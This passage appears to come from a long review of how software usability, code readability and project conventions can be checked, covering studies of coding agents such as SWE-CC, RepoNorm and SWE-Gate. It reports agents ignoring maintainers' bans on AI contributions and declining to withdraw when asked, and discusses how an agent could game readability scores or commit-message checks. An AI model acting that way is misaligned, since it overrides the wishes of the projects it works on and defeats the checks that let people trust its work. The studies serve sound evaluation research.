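| 3. It is easy to use | 5 | 4 |
| 4. I would need technical support | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Its functions are well integrated | 4 | 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8. It is cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
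| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 1 | 4 |

The points add up to 31, and 31 × 2.5 gives a score of 77.5, which is not a percentage. It is above the average of about 68 that usability researcher Jeff Sauro found across some 500 studies. Full marks on the first statement would have raised the score to 87.5, but the customer needs the export only once a year, at tax time, and has no wish to use it more often. The ten lost points reflect a mismatch between the questionnaire and the context of use, so no change to the export will recover them.

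### Web accessibility as a test case

Accessibility, which concerns use by people with the widest range of needs and abilities, should be the part of usability most likely to be checkable by machine. The World Wide Web Consortium has worked on its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) for more than two decades. Version 2.2, from 2023, has 86 success criteria, each worded so that a tester can decide whether a page passes.

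Some readability requirements can be checked by arithmetic. Text of ordinary size must have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background. The ratio is (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05), where L₁ and L₂ are the luminances of the lighter and the darker color on a scale from 0 to 1. On a white background, the gray with hex code #767676 has a ratio of 4.54 and passes. Hardly anyone could tell it apart from the next lighter gray, #777777, which has a ratio of 4.48 and fails.

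Most criteria are only partly like this.

| What WCAG asks for | What a tool can establish | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Images have a text alternative | Some text is present | Whether the text serves the same purpose as the image |
| Pages have descriptive titles | There is a title | Whether it describes the page |
| Videos have captions | There is a caption track | Whether the captions match the speech |
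| Everything works from a keyboard | Which elements the tab key reaches | Whether someone can complete an order that way |

In 2013 Markel Vigo, Justin Brown and Vivienne Conway tested six automated accessibility checkers. The tools covered at most half of the success criteria and found between 14% and 38% of the actual violations, and some of those that found more also raised more false alarms. Deque, a company that makes an accessibility checker, reported in 2021 that its automated tests accounted for 57% of the issues found in audits covering more than 13,000 pages.

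Part of the difference comes from Deque counting every occurrence of a problem. Low contrast, which tools detect well, made up about 30% of the total. If a checkout page has ten pale gray links and a pop-up calendar that a keyboard user can't leave, a tool that reports only the links has found 91% of the issues, but a customer who can't use a mouse still can't buy anything.

Checking every WCAG success criterion by hand still won't find every accessibility problem. In 2012 Christopher Power and colleagues watched 32 blind people use 16 websites and recorded 1,383 problems, only about half of which fell under any criterion. According to the guidelines themselves, even a page that meets every criterion will not be accessible to everyone. Automated tools miss some violations of the criteria, and the criteria leave out some of the problems people have. Language models may reduce the number of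 missed violations, since they can now describe pictures well enough to detect that "image1.png" is a poor description of a coffee mug, but they do nothing about problems that no criterion covers.

The figures also hold only if developers aren't working to satisfy the tool. If a shop requires a clean report before each release, the quickest way to get one is to give every picture the text alternative "image". The report then shows no missing alternatives, but a blind customer hears "image" for each picture, which is arguably worse than hearing nothing.

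### Language models as simulated users

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so several groups have tried using language models in place of participants. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, using first-click tests. In these tests, a participant sees a task and a picture of a page, and indicates where they would click first. The paper uses 12 such studies from real design work, with 45 tasks and 3,431 participants, and has OpenAI's GPT-4.1 simulate a population matching each original sample.

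In 71% of tasks, the model and the participants clicked the same element most often. In 53%, the distribution of the model's clicks differed significantly from that of the participants. People clicked on an average of nine different elements per task, compared with about five in the simulation. In most tasks, nearly all of the model's clicks went to a single element whose wording was related to the task. Real participants misread labels, tapped banners that weren't links, and went to the contact page when they were lost, but these behaviors were rare in the simulation. Detailed personas, more random sampling and the newer GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning did not usefully improve the results.

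A 71% match may not be good enough, even for a first draft. Suppose 70% of customers click "Download orders" and 20% click "Invoices", where there is no export. A simulation that sends everyone to "Download orders" gets the most common choice right but misses the 20% who click the wrong option, which is what the designer needed to know.

The result calls for caution. All three researchers work for UXtweak, a company whose platform runs tests with real participants. They gave the models a written list of clickable areas because the models couldn't reliably locate points in an image. Both models are also well behind current ones. However, a simulated user has to make the mistakes people make, and the models' age doesn't easily explain why those mistakes were missing, since better models make fewer mistakes.

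*Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (Gao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2026) had agents explore working websites, instead of looking at pictures of them, and score their usability. The sites were clones, some with planted defects such as missing feedback or actions that a user can't undo. Without special training, the five models tested did worse than chance or only slightly better at scoring the undamaged version higher. These were small or open models, including GPT-5-mini, so the result is weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. Training on pairs of good and damaged sites helped considerably.

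On real websites, the agents sometimes failed to get past a login check and reported this as a usability fault. The reports accurately described what the agents had experienced, but a customer with a password would have had no trouble. Automated tools can also miss real faults. *Will AI also replace inspectors* (2025) describes an earlier tool based on GPT-4 that largely agreed with human experts but overlooked visual problems that were evident to them.

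Simulated users are still useful before testing with real ones. Researchers who tried *UXAgent* (2025), a system that generates simulated test participants, found the behavior "not like real humans" but very helpful for improving the design of a study. An agent built by Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents for Web Testing*, explored 120 academics' personal websites and found 29 usability issues, many of which traditional tools had missed. An agent doesn't need to behave like a human to report a dead link or overlapping text, because these trouble nearly every visitor. But it can't yet measure the share of actual first-time customers who succeed, which is the figure in the fit criterion.

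### Predicting readability from ratings

Research on readable code started from people's opinions. In a study published in full in 2010, Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer had 120 people each rate the readability of 100 Java snippets from 1 to 5. They computed 25 surface features of each snippet, such as line length, indentation and the number of identifiers (the names of variables and functions), and trained a model to predict from these whether its average rating was high or low. The model predicted the average better than a typical individual rater did.

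An average hides disagreement among raters, so a model can come close to the average readability rating without predicting how any one reader will rate the code. In 2011 Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu did better on the same ratings with just three measurements, which covered the snippet's size and the variety of its contents. They still described readability as a subjective property that does not lend itself to direct automated measurement.

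A readability rating measures how readable code looks, but a reader may find code pleasant and still misunderstand it. Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2017), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, therefore tested understanding directly. They asked 46 participants to work through eight snippets each and recorded whether participants thought they understood the code, how well they actually understood it, and how long they took. None of the metrics they tried captured understandability. A larger version of the study in 2019, with 121 metrics and 63 developers, had the same result.

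The negative result was slightly overstated. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) reports that other researchers used different statistical methods and found small but significant correlations between features of code and understanding. These correlations are of scientific interest, but a small correlation across hundreds of snippets gives a team no basis for rejecting a particular function.

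*A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* links the weak correlations to large differences in participants' skill and experience. If a snippet takes one developer a minute and another ten, the effect of its line lengths is hard to see. On this account, the metrics failed partly because they left out the reader, an omission that ISO's definition of usability avoids.

### The readability of generated code

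The question has become more pressing because people now review a lot of code they did not write. Generated code does well on average readability scores. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared Python code by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, with human code for 2,735 tasks. The generated version scored higher in 57% of comparisons on tasks from real projects and in 51% on programming puzzles.

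Human and generated code scored similarly but had different faults. Two of the researchers read sampled pairs and found that the less readable human code mostly lacked comments or mixed styles. The less readable generated code was most often too complicated for its job, and the next most common fault was comments that repeated the code. The models also introduced unexplained library calls, several variables for one purpose, and unnecessary blank lines. Reviewers will need to learn to check for superfluous explanations as well as missing ones.

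Two studies tested how far readability scores can be trusted. Ye, Ran and colleagues built their scoring model from four older families of readability features, and it classified about three quarters of human-rated snippets correctly. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, gave several of the older models a harder test. They took 100 Java classes from well-maintained projects and damaged each in up to 13 ways, such as by deleting comments, replacing names with unrelated words or inserting irrelevant code. A sound model should score the damaged version lower. They also compared each model's ranking of 1,100 snippets with human ratings, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

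| Readability measure | Correlation with human ratings | Lower score after damage to names | Lower score after any damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posnett's model | 0.53 | 33% | 34% |
| Scalabrino's model | 0.49 | 24% | 61% |
| Dorn's model | 0.42 | 56% | 80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, asked directly | 0.54 | 99% | 96% |
| Wang and Barr's model | 0.63 | 91% | 94% |

The weakness on names is serious. Naming a customer's total "banana" would annoy any reader, but it barely changes line lengths or nesting, so it has little effect on the output of a model that relies on such features. Wang and Barr's own model combines 11 measurements, including how difficult each name is for a small language model to predict from the code before it. Its lead in the first column may be slightly overstated, because they chose the 11 measurements using all six sets of ratings.

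GPT-6.1 Sol caught nearly all of the deliberate damage, but its ratings of undamaged code were erratic. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.76 on one set of snippets and 0.21 on Buse and Weimer's. One snippet of three dense statements averaged 2.6 out of 5 among 121 people, but the model gave it 18 out of 20. The model identified the unexplained numbers and the overlong line but deducted little for them.

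Human judgments of code also vary. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, showed 73 software engineers 2,944 pairs of Python snippets that solved the same problem in different ways. Three engineers rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). Two engineers' ratings of the same pair differed by an average of 1.49 points when the snippets varied in readability, and by 1.93 when they varied in the amount of commenting.

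By comparison, two people who each picked a whole number from 0 to 5 at random would differ by 1.94 on average. So on comments, one expert's preference was hardly any help in guessing another's. The disagreement may reflect firm but opposite tastes rather than carelessness, since all of the engineers had passed a test on telling more commented code from less.

Disagreement is milder, but does not disappear, when the code belongs to somebody's actual work. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026), programmers compared pairs of generated code from which a developer had already chosen one. Their majority vote matched the developer's choice for 83% of code completions, 70% of chat answers and 67% of edits, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With only 30 examples of each kind, the differences between the three figures may be due to chance.

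### Differing readers and failing measures

Readability is hard to check for two separate reasons, which are easy to confuse because both appear as a low correlation between a score and people's judgments.

Readers may disagree about which code is more readable. One of Mokhova and colleagues' pairs has two versions of a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, one with a single comment and one with a comment at every step. One engineer strongly preferred the heavily commented version and gave it a 5. The other two clearly preferred the version with a single comment and gave the heavily commented one a 1. A better metric would not help, because there is no single right answer. The team has to decide whom the code is for. A requirement such as "A programmer who knows Python but not this project can add a column to the export within an hour" identifies the user and the task, as "specified users"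 and "specified goals" do for an interface. A project's style rules can also end the disagreement by imposing an answer.

A readability measure can also be wrong when readers agree. Wang and Barr give the example of a famously compact function that finds the day of the week using a table of month offsets hidden in a string. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible score, but four established readability models each ranked it above at least roughly three quarters of the 1,100 snippets, presumably because it is so short. Specifying the intended reader would not resolve this disagreement, because all five developers gave the same score.

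Nobody wrote that function to please a readability model. Once a programmer or an agent gains from a higher score, such cases stop being rare accidents. Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, reduce readability to three properties: many comments, good names, and low cyclomatic complexity (roughly, few separate paths through the code). They then adjust a model's internal activity while it writes, so as to push its code toward all three. Take the loop that writes the CSV export:

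```
# Loop over the orders
for order in orders:
    # Write the order
    writer.writerow(order)
```

Half of these four lines are comments, and neither tells a programmer anything. Compare:

```
for order in orders:
    # A leading "=" would run as a formula in a spreadsheet
    writer.writerow(escape(order))
```

Here the density of comments is only a third, but the one comment explains code that the next programmer might otherwise delete as pointless. Rewarding a model for comment density would push it toward the first version. Ye, Ran and colleagues found that redundant comments are among the most common faults in generated code, so the reward would strengthen an existing tendency.

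Gao, He and colleagues describe four users who each want a different change to the same code snippet, and they make the strength of each adjustment variable so that a beginner can ask for more comments than an expert. This is a reasonable way to accommodate differing tastes, but turning the setting down only reduces the number of comments an expert gets and doesn't make them more useful.

Wang and Barr hope that readability scores will guide the training of models and help agents improve their own code. Their score is probably the best candidate so far, and it penalized most of the damage they tried. But they chose the 13 kinds of damage in advance, whereas a model in training would keep any change that raised the score. One of the score's 11 measurements is the number of operators per line, which a model can lower by spreading a simple formula over several lines with a new variable on each.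 Human readers would have to rate code again after training, since their earlier ratings cover only code that nobody had written to score well.

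## Conventions of a codebase

A *convention* is a practice that a project's code follows and that its maintainers expect new code to follow, whether or not anyone has written it down. Conventions can settle disagreements between programmers about comments, names or layout, but they cover much more than style. For the CSV export, they determine how the new code formats dates, which function it calls to check permissions, and whether the change needs an entry in the release notes, even though the export could produce a correct file without following any of them.

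A convention holds only within its project, and two good projects can require opposite things. Django, a web framework written in Python, requires an issue number in the message that describes each commit (a recorded change to the code), while Flask, another Python web framework, prohibits one. Django's convention is also to write these messages in the past tense with a final period, while most projects use the imperative without a period. A long history is easier to search when every message has the same form, and it hardly matters which form a project chooses.

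Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, collected 823 mandatory rules from 12 Python projects and found that only 12 of the rules had a similarly worded counterpart in another project. A language model trained on thousands of projects tends to follow their most common practice, which in Django produces the wrong commit message. Projects also differ in how they treat agents' work. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that differences between repositories made up about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stay open, after accounting for the agent and the change. Repositories differed more in how long agents' pull requests stayed open than in how long people's did. The data don't explain why, and few of the repositories had a stated policy on agents.

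Maintainers write some conventions in a contributor guide, which a contributor can read in an afternoon, or in the template for new pull requests. They put others in the configuration of tools that format or inspect code, and increasingly in instruction files for agents, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Some conventions appear only in review threads, where a maintainer once explained to a contributor why the project does things differently, and ten years of threads are too many to read before fixing a bug. Others exist only in the code, as a pattern that similar functions share.

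### From contributor guides to checks

Dang and colleagues built SWE-CC, a benchmark published in October 2026, by turning written conventions into checks. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read the contributor documentation of the 12 projects and split it into 1,759 rules, each with a condition and a required behavior. For example, the documentation of SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, includes the instruction "Keep the first line 71 characters or less". The resulting rule applies whenever an agent makes a commit and limits the first line of the commit message to 71 characters.

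Each rule then had to meet three criteria. The first was that a check had to have something to examine. This was usually the finished files or the commit message, but some rules required two versions of the code. For example, a test for a bug fix should fail on the old code and pass on the new. Other rules, such as running the tests before committing, required a record of the agent's actions because the final code doesn't show whether the agent followed them.

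The second criterion was that someone could write down what failure would look like. The researchers don't count a failure condition as written down if it needs a word such as "reasonably", "usually" or "appropriate". They call a rule with such a condition a judgment rule, because the standard is in the reviewer's head rather than in the documentation.

These two criteria left 989 rules in scope. The third, that a rule be mandatory, removed 166 recommendations and left 823 rules. It was not always obvious from the rule itself whether it was mandatory. For example, Django's 72-character limit for commit messages is almost the same as SymPy's, but it counted as a recommendation because the surrounding text allows exceptions.

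It would be a mistake to treat the 770 rules that fell out of scope as 770 judgment rules. They fell out for four different reasons:

- The test setup never produced the evidence, as with a rule about screenshots or replies to reviewers.
- The documentation did not state what counts as passing.
- Another rule already covered the same point.
- The rule depended on an outside fact, such as whether the contributor was new to the project.

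Of these reasons, only a missing standard makes a rule a judgment rule. The paper gives no separate total for each reason, so there are at most 770 judgment rules. A separate total would still be too low, because the researchers classified each rule by the first reason that applied, in the order above, and only noted any others. For example, a rule that screenshots should be clear would be classified as lacking evidence, although it also requires judgment.

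### Exact and approximate checks

All 823 mandatory rules became short programs, but only 294 of these checks are *exact*, meaning that they test directly whether the rule is followed. The other 529 are *approximate*, meaning that they test for a visible trace of what the rule requires. They can err because the trace can be present when the requirement isn't met, or absent when it is.

Django's rule for commit messages needs both kinds of check. One agent wrote this message, which complies:

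> Fixed #29528 -- Made URLValidator reject invalid characters in the username and password.

The program can check the final period conclusively by looking at the last character. Tense is harder to check because no short rule identifies the past tense in English. The program checks the first word of the message and the first word after a prefix such as "Fixed #29528 --". It accepts the message if either word ends in "-ed" or is on a list of 118 irregular forms, such as "made" and "wrote".

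Dang and colleagues compared this check with a human reading of 3,661 commit messages that agents had written for Django. The two agreed on 99.6% of the messages. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the word "Fixed" in the prefix satisfied the check although the description after it was imperative. The other disagreement was over "Doc'd", short for "documented", which was missing from the list. The check would also accept "Speed up the test suite.", since "speed" ends in "-ed", but no agent wrote anything like that.

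An agent that earned a reward from this check could start every message with "Fixed" and then use whatever tense it liked.

Other approximate checks rely on traces with a looser connection to the rule:

| Rule | What the check looks for | When it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Write "astropy" for the software package and "Astropy" for the project behind it | Either of the two spellings | The sentence means the other one |
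| Code copied from elsewhere into Matplotlib needs a compatible license | New files in the folder meant for outside code | Somebody puts the copied code in another folder |
| Scikit-learn's reference pages must list features due for removal | An edit to the list in the same change | The edit adds the wrong name |

Each check came with small test cases, normally one that satisfies the rule, one that violates it and one to which it doesn't apply. According to the guide for writing the checks, these tests record how the writer interpreted the documentation but don't show that the interpretation is correct. Two software engineers therefore compared a sample of 150 checks with the original documentation. They accepted an estimated 87.2%, and most of the faulty checks applied a rule to things it does not cover. Neither engineer maintains any of the projects, so a maintainer might read some of the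 rules differently.

### Compliance with and without the rules

Dang and colleagues gave 500 real bug reports to agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, none of which is among the strongest models of late 2026. Each model ran in two scaffolds, which are programs that let a model read files and run commands. The agents had to fix the bug, commit the change and write a pull request description.

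In one condition, the agents were given the web address of the project's guidelines and told to read them first. They fixed more than 80% of the bugs but complied with only 55.7% of the applicable rules in one scaffold and 58.2% in the other. They tried to fetch a guideline page in just 28.9% of runs and got at least some of its text in 12.6%.

In the other condition, the researchers put all the project's rules in a local file. Agents opened it in 91.6% of runs, and compliance rose to 64.4% and 67.0%. The best combination, DeepSeek V4 Flash in the OpenHands scaffold, reached 71.2%. The share of bugs fixed hardly changed. Counting only the exact checks moved the compliance rates by less than five percentage points, so the approximate checks do not explain the low rates.

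A compliance rate gives every violation the same weight. Django's guidelines require tests of true-or-false results to use `assertIs(x, True)`. In the paper's opening example, an agent wrote `assertTrue(all(...))` instead. `assertTrue` also accepts values such as the number 5, but Python's `all` returns only True or False, so here both versions test the same thing. A maintainer might well ask for the change, but it is a much smaller fault than a missing test.

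The rate can also reward an agent for doing less. In one comparison, six rules applied to a bare one-line commit, which satisfied them all and scored 100%. A submission with a full description and release notes satisfied 23 of the 24 rules that applied to it and scored 96%. Another problem is that 304 of the 823 rules applied in none of the 8,000 runs, mostly because they concern work that a bug fix doesn't involve.

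### Instruction files for agents

Conventions can also go in a file that the agent loads automatically, so that it does not have to fetch them. Early studies of whether such files help agents finish tasks had mostly discouraging results. Gloaguen (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found that the files did not generally raise success rates and increased costs by over 20% on average, although agents followed the instructions in them well. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) attributes the lack of effect to the tasks, which agents failed because they lacked the skill to write the code rather than knowledge of the project.

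Neither result is a reason to leave conventions out of these files, because success in such studies means passing tests, and tests rarely cover conventions. In SWE-CC, supplying the rules improved compliance by almost nine percentage points and left the success rate about the same. Gloaguen, too, considers the files useful for specifying unusual coding practices.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, tested compliance directly, using 6,541 commits that agents had made in 268 public repositories. They began with 14,902 candidate instructions from 621 versions of instruction files. A language model judged that 6,552 of these were explicit, could be acted on, and would have a visible effect on the resulting files. "Run the linter", for example, is explicit, but running a linter (a tool that inspects code for faults) leaves no trace in the files. Another model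 wrote an acceptable checking script for 4,123 of the instructions, and 2,053 of those applied to at least one commit.

The mean compliance rate was 59.8%, but few instructions were near the mean. In the commits that the researchers could check, agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. Voria and colleagues conclude that one can learn little about compliance with the other instructions by spot-checking a few.

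Part of the split probably comes from the measurement. Half of the instructions had at most three applicable commits, and about a quarter had only one, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%. The split remains among instructions with at least five applicable commits, but faulty scripts could also produce it. Only 67 of the 94 scripts that a researcher read implemented their instruction correctly. The most common fault was to treat an example from the instruction file as a requirement. A script that requires one particular filename will report a violation in nearly every commit, so the instruction will seem never to be followed. Many other scripts report compliance whenever they find nothing to check.

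This study conflicts with Gloaguen's less than it first seems to, because an instruction can change what agents usually do and still leave many violations. As Voria and colleagues describe it, Gloaguen's evidence was that agents used a tool far more often when the instruction file named it.

### Conventions that exist only in the code

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RepoNorm, a system that searches a project for its conventions before an agent starts work. Some of these conventions are written down. The contributor guide of Jinja, a library for filling in web page templates, requires each code change to come with tests, updated documentation and a changelog entry. Working without RepoNorm, an agent using the model Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to a Jinja function. It wrote tests, updated the function's description and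 passed all 171 functional checks, but it did not update the changelog, which the task description had not mentioned.

Other conventions have to be inferred. Jinja's filters are functions that a template applies to a value, such as `first`, which returns the first item of a list. An empty list has no first item, so somebody had to choose what the filter returns in that case. RepoNorm works out the convention in four steps:

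1. A language model notices that `first` and `random` treat an empty list alike. Both return a special "undefined" value, whose behavior the user of the library can configure.
2. The model proposes a general rule that every filter which reduces a list to a single value returns "undefined" for an empty list.
3. The system goes through the functions in the file that defines the filters and looks for exceptions. `last`, `min` and `max` fit the rule. But `sum` returns its starting value, normally 0, and `join`, which strings the items together, returns an empty text.
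4. The model narrows the rule to filters that *select* an item from the list, namely `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max`. The system then checks it again.

The narrowed rule makes sense, because an empty list has a sum, zero, but no largest element. The five matching filters are weaker evidence for it than they appear, since `min` and `max` share a helper function and therefore count as one case. RepoNorm can also use the project's history. For example, when Jinja's maintainers moved the asynchronous version of `first` into the same file as the ordinary one, they kept its behavior for empty lists.

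RepoNorm marks this convention as "observed", to distinguish it from those that a project requires or recommends. That caution is justified, because the code looks the same whether the maintainers agreed on the behavior or one programmer happened to write five functions alike. The convention also leaves some new cases undecided. Suppose a contributor adds a `median` filter. It returns 2 for the list 1, 2, 9, which contains 2, but 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 10, which doesn't contain 2.5. The five existing filters don't show whether `median` counts as selecting an item, so a maintainer would have to decide what it returns for an empty list.

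Unwritten conventions can affect users as well as maintainers. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into pieces for language models, repairs certain malformed characters before they reach its core encoder. An agent added a way to split long texts that sent them to the encoder without this repair, and its patch passed all 18 functional checks. In the online shop, the equivalent would be an export that reads orders directly from the database and skips the usual permission check. Tests of the file's contents would miss the problem if the test customer was entitled to see every row.

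He, Zhang and colleagues tested RepoNorm with three models on 121 tasks from six projects. They distinguished conventions about the program's behavior from those about what should accompany a change, such as tests, documentation and changelog entries.

| Model | Behavior, without RepoNorm | Behavior, with RepoNorm | Accompanying work, without RepoNorm | Accompanying work, with RepoNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
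| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 96% | 34% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95% | 94% | 32% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 88% | 90% | 25% | 33% |

Agents already followed nearly all the behavioral conventions, perhaps because copying the surrounding code is often enough. They were much worse at the accompanying work, and RepoNorm helped there. Automatically generated documentation of the code gave no comparable improvement, so the benefit seems to come from stating what a contributor must do rather than describing how the project works.

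With RepoNorm, the best model produced only 10 patches out of 121 that passed all functional tests and satisfied every applicable convention. Without it, the model produced 4, and a difference that small could be due to chance. About one in seven of the RepoNorm conventions that the researchers sampled was wrong. Some of the compliance checks are also crude. The documentation check, for example, detects only whether a patch changed the right document, and it accepted 39 test patches with misleading new documentation.

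### Conventions in review threads

Review threads record the reasons for a project's rules as well as the rules themselves. Yu, Wang and colleagues describe a Django bug that produced duplicate database results. The first fix added a call to `distinct()`, which removes duplicates, and it passed the tests. Developers later withdrew it because it did not work properly with the PostgreSQL database. The bug stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers of a new pull request compared three solutions and chose `Exists()`. When the researchers gave the bug to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, the agent used `distinct()` and passed every test.

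*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-SHIELD, a benchmark built from discussions like this one. Language models extracted design constraints from review comments, and human annotators checked which constraints were relevant to which bugs. The benchmark has 1,787 constraints for 495 issues in six projects. They cover matters such as error handling and consistency between functions, but not simple style rules.

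A script cannot check most of these constraints, because programmers can satisfy the same constraint with very different code. Three language models therefore classified each patch by vote as satisfying the constraint, violating it or falling outside its scope. Their verdicts matched human experts' verdicts on 80.8% of 318 sampled patches.

Between 32.64% and 50.20% of the agents' patches satisfied every constraint that applied to them. The rest include some patches to which no constraint applied. Excluding those, the range is roughly 43% to 57%.

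Passing the tests was almost unrelated to satisfying the constraints. The researchers measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and the highest value for any agent was 0.1157. Grading errors could hide part of a real association, but if the grading models were wrong at random about one time in five, a true value of about 0.19, which is still weak, would produce the observed 0.12.

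The researchers also gave agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their patches. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches that violated a constraint fell from 37.15% to 30.80%. The share stayed above 30% for every model, and all but one passed fewer tests after revising. Some patches that human developers had written and approved also violated constraints. A violation is not always a defect, because a constraint from a review thread records how maintainers once weighed a problem, and they may weigh it differently next time.

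*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only constraints that a test can check, so it doesn't need language models as graders. In one example from Pydantic, a data validation library, a contributor implemented a new feature by changing a public format, and a reviewer pointed out that this would break other people's programs. One test can check that the feature works, and another can check that code written for the old format still runs.

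The benchmark has 303 tasks in 75 repositories. In each task, the agent is given a bug to fix and a constraint to follow, with separate tests for each. Agents using four models produced 644 patches that fixed the bug, but 221 of these (34.3%) violated the constraint.

That result is strong evidence about following instructions but weaker evidence about conventions. To build each task, the researchers took a constraint from a code review in one project and planted a suitable bug in another project, whose maintainers may never have asked for that constraint. They also discarded review comments that concerned naming or formatting or were too vague to verify.

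### Not found, not followed, not settled

An agent can break a convention because it never found the rule or because it found the rule and did not follow it. It can also disappoint a maintainer when there was no settled rule to find. SWE-CC gives the best evidence for separating the first two causes, because the same agents worked with and without the rules in a local file. These are the average compliance rates in the OpenHands scaffold:

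| Kind of rule | Web address only | Rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Tests and test style | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Git and commit conventions | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Documentation | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Pull request and release information | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Agents violated commit conventions mostly because they had not found the rules. Giving them the rules removed nearly three-quarters of the violations. These rules are arbitrary and easy to follow once an agent knows them, so it makes sense that the text alone was usually enough. Jinja's contributor guide requires a changelog entry, and that rule is probably similar.

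Documentation violations, by contrast, hardly changed when agents had the file, even though it included the documentation rules, so most of them look like *rules not followed*. Across all categories and both scaffolds, the local file removed only about a fifth of the violations. Some of the remaining violations came from faulty checks or from runs in which the agent did not open the file. But SWE-Gate also suggests that agents often break rules they have been given, since the task itself stated the constraint and agents still broke it in a third of their otherwise successful patches.

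The low figures for AI-assisted contributions are partly unfair to the agents. Eighteen of the 823 checks concern a human contributor, and most of these are in this category. An agent working alone cannot honestly satisfy them, for instance when a rule requires a person to certify that they have read and understood the change.

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on 106 issues from 49 repositories, some of which ban AI contributions or require contributors to disclose the use of AI. Without prompting, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 3.5% of runs, and 97.6% of violations occurred in runs where the agent had never opened it.

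Failure to find the rule explains only some of these violations. When the researchers quoted the rule in a file that the agent loads automatically, disclosure rose well above its unaided level for three of the four agents, to as much as 77%. But three agents still never declined to contribute to projects with a ban, and the fourth declined in 3 of 30 runs. Even when a message told the agents that they had violated the ban and asked them to withdraw, the most compliant agent did so in only 23% of cases. An agent that never opened the policy would therefore usually have ignored the ban even if it had read it.

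Bans on AI contributions also create a conflict between the user, who has asked for a bug fix, and the project's maintainers, who do not want one from an AI. If the agent submits the patch, it does what the user asked, and searching more thoroughly for the project's rules would not change that.

*Rules never settled* are largely missing from the compliance figures because the researchers removed them in advance. SWE-CC excludes rules without a written failure condition, SWE-Gate discards vague review comments, and Voria and colleagues keep only instructions whose results a script can check. A high score on any of these benchmarks would therefore be weak evidence of how an agent handles cases a project has left open. SWE-SHIELD includes more of these cases, which also makes its verdicts less certain.

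Voria and colleagues advise people who write instruction files to avoid phrases such as "when appropriate", which leave the interpretation to the model. This is good advice when the writer knows what is appropriate but has not written it down. If nobody has decided what is appropriate, deleting the phrase produces a rule that will sometimes be wrong. For example, "add a comment to every function" is easier to check than "add comments when appropriate", but it would fill the project with redundant comments, which are already too common in generated code.

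## Sensible behavior on unanticipated inputs

A project's conventions mostly cover situations its maintainers have met before. Users also give programs input that nobody considered. A written requirement can leave such a case open, but the program will still return a result, show an error, crash or run forever.

Most specifications are *partial*, meaning that they constrain the program on some inputs and not on others. The usual form has two parts. A *precondition* P is a condition that the input must meet, and a postcondition Q relates the input to the result. A program f satisfies the specification if:

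> For every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, f(x)) holds.

When P(x) is false, the program satisfies this sentence whatever it does, just as an export that crashes at 51 requests a minute still meets the bound on its speed. For example, a function might compute the average value of a customer's orders by dividing their total value by the number of orders, with the precondition that there is at least one order. If a customer has no orders, the function could return 0, show an error or delete the customer's account, and a verifier would accept all three.

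### Undefined behavior in C

The standard for the programming language C calls this freedom *undefined behavior*. The current edition, quoted in Svoboda's *Educational Undefined Behavior White Paper*, applies the term to erroneous code or data "for which this document imposes no requirements". ISO's *undefined behavior* (2005), an entry from an earlier text of the standard, lists permitted responses ranging from ignoring the situation, with unpredictable results, to stopping with an error message. *Implicit Undefined Behavior in C* (Keaton, 2018) explains that behavior is also undefined when the standard does not mention it, because the standard then imposes no requirements on it.

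C's designers accepted such gaps partly for speed. The function `memcpy` copies data from one region of memory to another, and its behavior is undefined if the regions overlap. Suppose a program has to move the letters ABCDE one place to the right. A simple loop that starts from the left writes A over B, then copies that new A over C, and ends with nothing but As. The function `memmove` behaves as if it first copied the letters to a temporary place, so it also works when the regions overlap. DevTut's *Undefined behavior* describes the choice between the two functions as a tradeoff between efficiency and generality, since most copying involves regions that don't overlap.

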